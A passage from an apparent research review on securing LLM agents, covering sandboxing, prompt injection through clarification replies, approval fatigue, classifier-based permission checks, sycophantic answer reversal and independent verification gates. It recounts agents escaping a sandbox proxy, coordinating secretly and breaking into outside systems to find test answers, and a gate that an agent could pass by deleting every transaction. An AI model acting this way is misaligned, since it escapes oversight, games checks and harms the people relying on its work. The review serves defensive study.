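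Other reports described project files that took effect in Claude Code before the user had said whether they trusted the project. Customers also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

Anthropic concludes from these failures that companies should prefer well-tested isolation software to software they write themselves, because its standard components held while the proxy it had written failed. This is a company's account of its own products, and it gives a success rate for only one of the incidents. The failures it describes involve stolen data, unauthorised actions or poor visibility, and none involves a wrong answer that a user went on to trust.

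### Capable agents and shared channels

Anthropic's confidence in standard components may not be justified for agents that are good at hacking. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test published by the security company Trail of Bits, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features that such an agent can exploit. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, which was about how its own products had held up in use, whereas the test used a model that was highly capable at hacking. But the two findings suggest that a sandbox adequate for a script that adds up invoices may be inadequate for the model that wrote the script, if somebody turns that model against the sandbox.

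The boundary can also fail after the agent has finished with its files, when a trusted program outside the sandbox uses them. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* (July 2026) describes failures of this kind that researchers found over several months in four coding agents. The agents' makers had fixed most of them by the time the article appeared.

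*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), opens by describing agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems that started looking for a way onto the internet in about April 2026. Their only permitted connection was a proxy for downloading software packages. By late May they had found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and got through. They also used it as a shared message board to divide up work, and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test.

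Detection failed as well as containment. According to Green, an internal team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted in early July, after the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on one of the company's research clusters.

No outside attacker prompted these agents, so the incident does not show how easily a supplier could cause something similar. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package store, and that these instructions changed the behavior of the agents that read them. Green compares this to a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and warns that email, chat and shared documents could carry such instructions between personal agents. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on self-copying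 prompt injections, although Green had not seen one outside a laboratory.

Isolating each agent more strictly would not close such a channel if the agents still have to read from and write to it. Suppose one agent in an accounts department reads a supplier's file and saves a note that its figures are reliable, and another agent uses the note when it checks the next invoice. Even if each agent ran in a sound sandbox, the supplier's claim would still reach the second agent as the first agent's finding. Anthropic sees a similar risk when a main agent trusts a report from a helper agent more than the raw material behind it. The department could stop the agents from sharing notes, but each would still have to read the supplier's files.

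## Asking the user: clarification, approval and correction

Somebody in the department may be able to tell whether the accounts agent's total is right, which a sandbox can't check. The employee who uploaded the file knows which month the request is about and may remember that the supplier billed one delivery twice. An agent can use this knowledge by asking for missing information (clarification), asking permission to act (approval), or revising its answer after criticism (correction).

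| | What the user knows and the agent doesn't | What the user sees only through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Which month or which order the request concerns | What the agent has read so far and why it needs to ask |
| Approval | Whether an action belongs to the task | Why the agent wants to run a command, and often what the command does |
| Correction | Roughly what the total should be | Which rows the agent added up and how it checked them |

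An attacker who misleads the agent also influences the account the user relies on. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. To check, most looked at the changed files (73.9%) or at the agent's logs and reasoning (67.0%). A user who receives only a total in a chat message has much less to inspect.

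### Attacks in the answer to a question

An agent that asks about an unclear request is less likely to guess wrong, but the answer is one more input that an attacker might influence. The benchmark *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, May 2026) measured this risk with 728 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. The tasks involve office work, messaging, travel and banking.

Each task has a complete version and a matching incomplete version, which lacks one detail the agent cannot look up, such as a date or a recipient. When an agent asked for the detail, another language model answered as the user. The ten agents asked in 54% to 81% of the incomplete tasks, and the results for incomplete requests cover only the tasks where they asked.

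The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal when the attack was in an ordinary tool's result and when it was in the reply to the agent's question.

| Model | Complete request, attack in a tool result | Incomplete request, attack in a tool result | Incomplete request, attack in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
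| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.7% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.7% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% |

Most of the added risk from asking for clarification comes from attacks in the reply, which agents trust. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that seeking clarification amplifies vulnerability, but asking a question did not in itself make most agents easier to fool. On the tasks where o3 asked, its vulnerability was 1.2 points lower than with the complete request when the attack was in a tool result, and 31.3 points higher when the attack was in the reply.

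Agents have good reason to trust the reply, since they requested it and it arrives in the user's name. When the attacker's goal was part of the user's original request, agents carried it out in 30% to 85% of cases, and even Opus 4.7 did so in 75.7%. The failure is that somebody else could write in the user's name. The model's compliance is not clearly a failure, because an agent is supposed to do what its user asks. Wording may also explain part of the increase, because a model composed each malicious reply to fit the agent's question.

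Sehwag and colleagues describe how an outsider's text could get into a user's reply. The user may copy it from a document that the attacker has altered. If the agent asks its question in a shared chat channel, other people or programs may be able to answer. For example, if the accounts agent asks which order the invoices belong to and the employee pastes the answer from the supplier's email, the agent receives the supplier's words as if the employee had written them.

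Agents under attack often completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so, as with the harmful patches, they would have passed a check of the requested work alone.

Two defences partly reduced the success rate of attacks in replies. Filtering suspicious passages out of messages lowered it from 35.7% to 27.0% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 24.3% to 12.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Restricting the agent's tools after the reply lowered it to 23.9% and 19.3%, respectively. Neither stops every attack, because the reply mixes the attack with information the agent needs, and the attacker may want the agent to misuse a tool that the task requires.

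The tests were simple, with one missing detail, one question and an attacker who did not adapt to the agent. Sehwag and colleagues expect higher rates in real conversations, which leave more room for planted text. But the benchmark assumes that the attacker has already planted text in the reply, which may be the hardest step. It also counts only unauthorised actions, so it does not measure how often a false detail in a reply would lead to a wrong answer.

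These results are not a reason to stop agents from asking questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites an experiment in which asking questions improved success on incomplete tasks by up to 74%. Restricting the format of replies would make asking safer. For example, if the agent asks for a date, the harness could accept only a date. This would block instructions, but not a false date.

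### Why people approve dangerous commands

In a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to approve an action before carrying it out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

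Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how people respond to a command they should refuse. Partway through each tester's coding session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught only 6. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

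Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more often they have to approve something. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

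If users accept 97% of ordinary commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, their approval favours safe commands by a factor *a*/*b*, calculated as in the first section, of only about 1.1. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on Anthropic's own staff, which would give it a factor of about 9. Both factors are rough because they combine figures from different groups of people and different sets of commands.

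The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than at work. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result. It built the classifier, published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and says that fewer interruptions let its models work longer and get more done.

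People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. The prompts were few and written in plain language, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep people alert. The actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and 88% of this group approved an unrequested call to the airport. The two rates therefore can't be compared directly, but they suggest that the number and wording of prompts matter a great deal.

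Reviewing code carefully does not guarantee careful approval of an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

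Even an attentive user may overlook the danger of letting an agent read false information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. This makes sense for protecting a computer, since reading a file changes nothing on it, but the accounts agent receives the supplier's false figures by reading a file.

### A classifier in the user's place

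Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with the classifier. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. The classifier makes a quick decision on most other actions and a second, slower one on any it flags.

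The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results that tools return. Anthropic withholds the reasoning so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It withholds tool results because they are the main route for an attacker's text, which can sway an LLM judge that reads it. The classifier judges only the resulting command. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the agent's command to send them is suspicious whatever prompted it.

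The drawback of this protection is that the classifier cannot trace where a value came from. If the accounts agent prepared a payment, the classifier would receive the account number but could not determine whether it came from the company's records or the supplier's file. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic separately scans tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the agent's context.

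In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a set of changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

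Anthropic's evidence from real use is consistent with the study with testers. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

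Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so nearly all the resistance came from the models. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run.

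When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present. The user then takes over from an agent that has repeatedly tried things it should not do. A user who has seen few prompts until then may pay more attention than the testers did, though the study did not examine this.

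Like a sandbox, auto mode does not check whether the answer is correct. Including a duplicated invoice in a total is not dangerous, so there would be no reason for the classifier or the user to stop it.

### Criticism that overturns a correct answer

A user who sees a wrong total can say so, but whether this helps depends on how well the agent distinguishes sound objections from mistaken ones. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* with a simulated judge that criticised a model's answers. One version objected to every answer, and a malicious version objected only to correct ones. The researchers told the models to assess the criticism and change an answer only when warranted.

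A single objection that gave no reason lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. In another experiment, the judge supported its objections with invented studies and experts. The table shows accuracy before and after one round with the version of the judge that objected to everything. WinoGrande, the other benchmark, asks which of two words completes a sentence.

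| Model | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after | WinoGrande, before | WinoGrande, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.0% | 66.7% | 74.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.3% | 68.0% | 72.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 54.6% | 87.1% | 39.8% |
| o3-mini | 97.2% | 92.9% | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| o4-mini | 97.6% | 95.4% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

After the criticism, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on WinoGrande. The two models trained to reason step by step, o3-mini and o4-mini, were much steadier.

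A judge that objects to everything also led models to correct some real mistakes, but not enough to make up for the correct answers they abandoned. Accuracy rose in only one of the 40 combinations of five models, four benchmarks and two styles of invented argument.

Models were more easily misled when the judge cited real evidence. Ming and colleagues built the WAFER-QA benchmark from 1,282 questions for which a search agent could repeatedly find web pages that seemed to support a different answer. When the judge cited these pages, the accuracy of most models fell by more than 50%, and only o4-mini did better. Some of the criticism was partly true. In one question about which product can be made from petroleum as a raw material, the expected answer is plastic bottles. The judge argued for aluminium cans because aluminium smelters use a material made from crude oil. This is correct, but it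 does not make the cans a petroleum product in the intended sense. A model could reasonably have said that the question was ambiguous, but even when the instructions invited such answers, models gave them in only 8% to 27% of cases.

Over four rounds of objections, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 often switched from a right answer to a wrong one and back. The final answer from an agent that does this depends on when the objections stop. Such switching was not among o4-mini's most common patterns.

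The judge was a language model. Unlike the judge, most real users don't object to every answer or invent studies, and they often know something relevant. An employee who says that the total is about twice the usual amount gives the agent a reason to look for duplicates. An agent can also rerun its script, while these models only reconsidered answers to questions. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. But agents may defer more to a user than to a judge, because they are trained to follow the user's wishes.

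An objection alone should probably carry little weight. If the employee only asks whether the agent is sure, the agent has learned nothing new about the invoices and has no reason to change a total it has checked. If the employee passes on the supplier's claim that the total is too low, the agent has learned what the supplier wants, but it needs to compare the claim with the order records before changing anything. The experiments with web evidence suggest that a plausible document from the supplier would make this harder.

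### Better questions instead of no questions

Wang and colleagues argue for redesigning how agents interact with users rather than removing users from the loop, even though people can approve dangerous commands and talk agents out of correct answers. Requests are often vague, and only the user knows some of what the agent needs, such as which risks the user will accept. A more capable model can't supply information that nobody has given it. Wang and colleagues add that a model guarding another model may be open to the same attacks.

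They also appeal to industry practice. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 products they examined asked users to approve actions, and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That argument is weaker now that Claude Code uses such a check by default, although it still returns control to the user after repeated blocks. The argument from missing information is stronger, but even if users know best what they want, they may still miss a bad command among dozens of approval prompts.

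Browser warnings about insecure websites are a precedent for agents' requests for approval. Most people ignored the early warnings, and some experts wanted to abolish them. Researchers instead simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic, and people heeded the new ones more often. Wang and colleagues propose that agents ask for approval only for risky actions, and that they resolve ambiguities before starting work, while the user is still thinking about the task. They also want users to be able to withdraw permissions, because most products make it much easier to widen an agent's access than to narrow it.

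In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without a close look. Such a comparison lets people examine the change without relying on the agent's description of it.

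Letting users set rules in advance worked less well in Yan's experiment than having them review each action. One group first decided whether the assistant could always, never or only with permission spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. These participants chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. They blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed every action individually. Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group later without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

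A system that learns rules from a user's past decisions can predict those decisions accurately without being a useful safeguard. Wang and colleagues cite one that predicts them with 85.1% accuracy, but on Claude Code's prompts, a system that approved everything would match users' decisions 97% of the time and stop nothing. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They recommend showing whether an action can be undone and letting users reject an entire approach instead of one command at a time.

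In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. The five commercial agents they tried often left users to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

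For the accounts department, a better design might ask the employee one question, just before payment. Ordinary software could show the total beside last month's and list any duplicate invoice numbers, so the employee wouldn't have to rely on the agent's own report. None of these studies tested whether such a display would help people catch wrong totals. If the employee wants the inflated total, the question has to go to someone else.

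## Checks kept separate from the agent's own judgement

The decision to accept an answer should rest on a check that neither the agent nor its untrusted inputs, such as the supplier's file, can rewrite. If the employee who uploads that file wants an inflated total, the company needs a check that the employee cannot influence either.

The principle of independent checking is much older than LLM agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces it to separation of privilege, the rule that a sensitive action should need more than one party's consent, and to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification. The standard treats a reviewing organisation as independent if the developer has no technical, managerial or financial control over it. But two organisations that meet this standard can still share blind spots if they use the same language model.

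### Another model, other evidence or a fixed program

A company can separate the check from the agent in several ways, and each removes a different influence.

| The check uses | In the invoice example | Influence it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | A second model reviews the total | The first model's leniency towards its own work | Planted text in the file misleads both models |
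| Other evidence | The reviewer consults the company's order records | False statements in the supplier's file | The records are wrong or incomplete |
| A fixed program | A script written in advance rejects repeated invoice numbers | Text that persuades a model | The data are false, or the script's author missed a case |

A second model is only partly independent of the first if both read the same file. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) assesses a reviewer on four points: whether it sees the conversation that produced the work, whether it remembers earlier reviews, whether it defers to the first model, and whether it is a different model. A reviewer could do well on all four and still believe a supplier's note in the file that an accountant has checked the figures.

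Having the same model check its answer in a new conversation is weaker still. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the analysis controlled for how lenient each reviewer was and how easy each error was to miss. A new conversation removes self-attribution bias, but the model may repeat its original mistake when it checks the answer.

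Choosing a model from a different developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same claims and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the probabilities that each check accepts a wrong answer, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Both accept it with probability

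b₁ × b₂ + ρ × √(b₁ × (1 − b₁) × b₂ × (1 − b₂))

If each check accepts 20% of wrong answers, as in the first section's calculation, two independent checks would both accept 4% of them. With one method of reading the models' internal states, the correlation between checks was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. At these correlations, both checks would accept 9.8% of wrong answers within families and 8.2% across them. The measured difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was smaller, 9.8% against 8.9%, and with another method the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. The formula suggests that a more accurate reviewer often helps more than a more different one.

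Nobody was trying to mislead these models. Separate evidence matters more when there is an attacker, because both models may read the same planted text.

### HALT: stopping when the evidence covers the question

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) moves the decision to stop searching out of the agent. It leaves the search agent unchanged and adds a small model, the verifier, that compares the retrieved text with a list of required claims. For example, the verifier could check the text that the accounts agent retrieves when it has to find the discount offered by whichever company filled the March order.

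1. Before the search, a language model reads only the question and lists the claims that the evidence must support. Here, one claim identifies the company and another gives its discount.
2. After each search, the verifier compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair a match, a partial match or no match.
3. HALT keeps the best label that each claim has received so far.
4. When every claim has a match, the search stops. Otherwise the agent searches again, up to a limit of eight rounds.

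Roh and Han tested HALT on a search agent that used Qwen2.5 3B. The agent rarely stopped by itself, reaching its limit on 78% to 88% of questions. They also tried HALT with clean claims taken from the benchmarks' own annotations, which a company would not have.

| Question set | Accuracy without HALT | Change in accuracy, generated claims | Change in searches, generated claims | Change in accuracy, clean claims | Change in searches, clean claims |
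|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.4% | +0.3 points | −17% | +1.5 points | −37% |
| HotpotQA | 30.6% | −0.1 points | −18% | −0.9 points | −45% |
| MuSiQue | 8.3% | −0.1 points | −2% | +0.3 points | −20% |

HALT reduced the number of searches with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy was already low and the reduction depended heavily on the quality of the claims.

The same test can also correct an agent that stops too early rather than too late. A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions at least one clean claim still had no match. When Roh and Han made it continue in those cases, accuracy over all questions rose by 2.7 to 8.2 points. Generated claims worked nearly as well as clean ones.

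HALT processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than the agent alone because its verifier reads a lot of text, but the verifier reads quickly. In a timed test on 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47.4 seconds to 40.6 with generated claims and 30.9 with clean ones.

An answer can be wrong even when every claim is covered. When the agent searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small prepared collection, HALT found full coverage for only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, even with clean claims. Full coverage was a useful signal, since 39% of those answers were right, compared with 11% across all questions. The other 61% may have been wrong partly because a small model extracted the answers from the evidence.

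None of the main experiments included an adversary, so HALT's resistance to one has to be inferred. Its best protection is that the list of claims exists before the agent reads any untrusted text, so planted text cannot add requirements to the list the way it does in attacks like LoopTrap. Precise claims should also help against lazy grounding, but the generated claims often named the wrong things to look for.

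The verifier is more exposed because it reads the retrieved sentences, so a false page that states each required claim outright would probably pass. The verifier also makes mistakes without an attacker. When Roh and Han swapped in the claims from an unrelated question, HALT still found full coverage for 3.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 19.6% of HotpotQA questions.

### Bounded Loops: a check the worker cannot write to

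A fixed program is less open to persuasion than a verifier model. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes agent loops in which such a program decides whether the work is acceptable. Each loop has a worker (the agent), a gate (the program) and a budget. The gate does not read the worker's account of what it did, and the worker may not change the files that hold the gate's code and reference data. Many companies keep their checks in the same code base as the work, where an agent could edit both.

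After each attempt, the harness looks for changes to the protected files and ends the run if it finds any. Otherwise, the gate examines the work and returns one of three verdicts: pass, which completes the step; reject, which leads to another attempt; or unable to judge, which stops the run. The harness acts on the verdict even if the agent disagrees. Wang (2026) likewise argues in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* that a warning from an agent's review of its own work offers protection only if the program must stop in response.

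The operator sets limits on attempts, tokens and time before the run, along with the number of attempts without progress after which the loop gives up. A task may have several steps, and a failure in a later step can send work back to an earlier one. If step *v* allows *m*ᵥ attempts and the whole task allows *R* rounds of such repairs, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of mᵥ over all steps)

Three steps with four attempts each and two repair rounds would need at most 36 attempts. The repair limit has to cover the whole task, because if each step had its own, two steps could keep sending work back to each other and resetting each other's limits. The proof guarantees that the task stops, though possibly without achieving anything, and it assumes that each run of the worker and the gate ends and that the task is not waiting for a person's approval.

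A run can exceed its declared time because the harness never interrupts the gate, since a half-finished check produces no verdict. The run can therefore last for its declared time plus the gate's. In the released software, the gate may take as long as the declared time, so a run can last twice as long as declared.

A limit also has to work in practice. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own software had checked the time limit only between attempts, so one loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds. All 69 loops in their catalogue declared a time limit, and anyone reading the settings would have thought it was enforced.

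### What the theorem proves

The central theorem is that if a run ends as done, its log contains a pass from the gate for every step, and the worker's claim to have finished did not affect the decision. The proof is that only one line of the program can mark a step as done, and that line depends on the gate's verdict. Anyone with the log can confirm that the passes are there. Each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes many later alterations, but someone who rewrote the whole file could hide the change unless a copy of the last fingerprint existed elsewhere.

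The theorem assumes that the harness runs as described and that the worker cannot alter the gate. It does not show that the gate's verdicts are right. For example, the oracle tests let the harmful patches through even though they were also out of the agent's reach. The theorem also does not show that the worker and the gate make different mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that if one model wrote both, it may have left the same case out of each.

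A check can look sound and still fail. In one loop, an agent was asked to repair a set of accounts that did not balance. The gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could meet both conditions by deleting every transaction, since an empty ledger balances. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions. The repaired gate also requires the original transactions to be present.

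A gate can also fail if it relies on a value that the party being checked controls. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation and found three cases in their own software. Comparing the accounts agent's sum with the supplier's own total has the same flaw, even if a protected program makes the comparison.

### Measuring the checker

The gate's false acceptance rate still has to be measured by experiment. Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged finished work in known ways and counted how often their gates accepted it. This exposed 47 faults in gates that had already passed review. After the faults were repaired, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged files, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.8%.

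The researchers then left the gates unchanged and tested them on files damaged in a new way, with the structure kept but the contents removed. The gates accepted 14 of 60 files (23.3%), including a data protection agreement with all the required headings and nothing under them. The earlier result of zero had shown only that the gates could catch the kinds of damage that had guided their repair.

Even 23.3% is not the rate for an agent's real mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test must use errors made by the same model that does the work, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones this model tends to make. Where an attacker may be involved, the test should also include errors caused by planted content.

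A gate's rate of accepting wrong answers matters more when the agent can retry. If a gate accepts 23.3% of wrong answers and the agent makes four wrong attempts that the gate judges independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.233)⁴, or 65%.

A company might add an LLM judge for requirements that are hard to check with a program. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow this only if the gate and the judge must both approve an answer. Then, however badly the judge performs, the combined check cannot accept a wrong answer that the gate alone would reject. A panel that decides by majority vote does not guarantee this.

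They conclude that an attacker who persuades the judge can only slow the run down, which is true of a single verdict but not of a loop with retries. With the first section's values, the gate accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If planted text leads the judge to reject half of the right answers that pass the gate but only a tenth of the wrong ones, the share of delivered answers that are right falls from 87% to 79%.

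### Plans and formats fixed in advance

A separate check acts after the agent has read the untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, instead describe designs that limit what that text can do. Once an agent has read untrusted input, the design should make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action.

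| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Prompt an unsuitable action from the list | Any request that the list does not cover |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside data | Change the contents of an email that the plan includes | The ability to choose a step based on earlier results |
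| Map and reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted value, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents |
| Two models | One model plans without seeing untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Change the value that the reader extracts | Explanations and examples, if a coding agent may see only formal descriptions of outside code |
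| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the data arrive | Change the data that the program passes on | The ability to judge whether the data answer the question |
| Minimal context | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the query that the model wrote from the request | Details of the request that the query left out |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything, instructions in a malicious file could lead it to send other documents to an attacker. If a separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice, the worst outcome is that the malicious file is emailed along with the invoices.

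Hiding data from the model does the most harm when the model has to check whether its results are sufficient. In one example, an agent answers questions from a company's databases and revises its queries until it decides that the results are sufficient. If the model never sees the data, text planted in the database cannot reach it, but the model can no longer judge whether the data answer the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could still influence this check through the user's request or the generated code. They suggest asking the user about the quality of the answer, but consider it impractical to have the user approve every step.

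They worked through ten such applications on paper and did not measure how much usefulness each design would lose. They expect an email assistant to lose little, because its sequence of actions seldom depends on what a message says. Research is a harder case because each search depends on what the last one found. These patterns therefore suit a narrow task like adding up invoices better than an open-ended one.

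### The supplier's spreadsheet under these designs

The accounts department could combine the designs. The agent writes its script from the user's request and a standard description of the columns, before any model reads the supplier's file. A protected program then checks that the file is not empty, that every row has a numeric amount, that no invoice number appears twice, and that each invoice matches an order and a delivery in the company's own records. If the check fails, the agent may try twice more before the file goes to a person.

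| Problem | What should stop it | When it still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A note in the file says that the figures are verified | No model reads the note | Someone gives the file to a model after a failed check |
| The agent reports success with rows missing | The protected program compares the rows included with those in the file | The script and the program use the same faulty software to read the file |
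| The supplier lists an invoice twice | The program rejects repeated numbers | The copy has a new number and the records cannot tell two similar deliveries apart |
| The supplier charges too much | The program compares the price with the order | The order does not state a price |
| The supplier bills for goods that never arrived | The program looks for a delivery record | Somebody in the warehouse recorded the delivery by mistake or for a bribe |
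| The employee asks for the wrong month | Nothing in this design | Always, unless someone else knows which month was due |

This design would reject more honest files than the original agent did. If a supplier renamed a column, typed an amount as text or sent a credit note without an order, a person would have to review the file, whereas an agent that read it could often have worked out what the supplier meant.

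The order and delivery records provide almost all the protection against false data. An employee who can edit those records can make an inflated invoice pass every test, so the company would have to give control of them to someone who neither requests the totals nor approves the payments.
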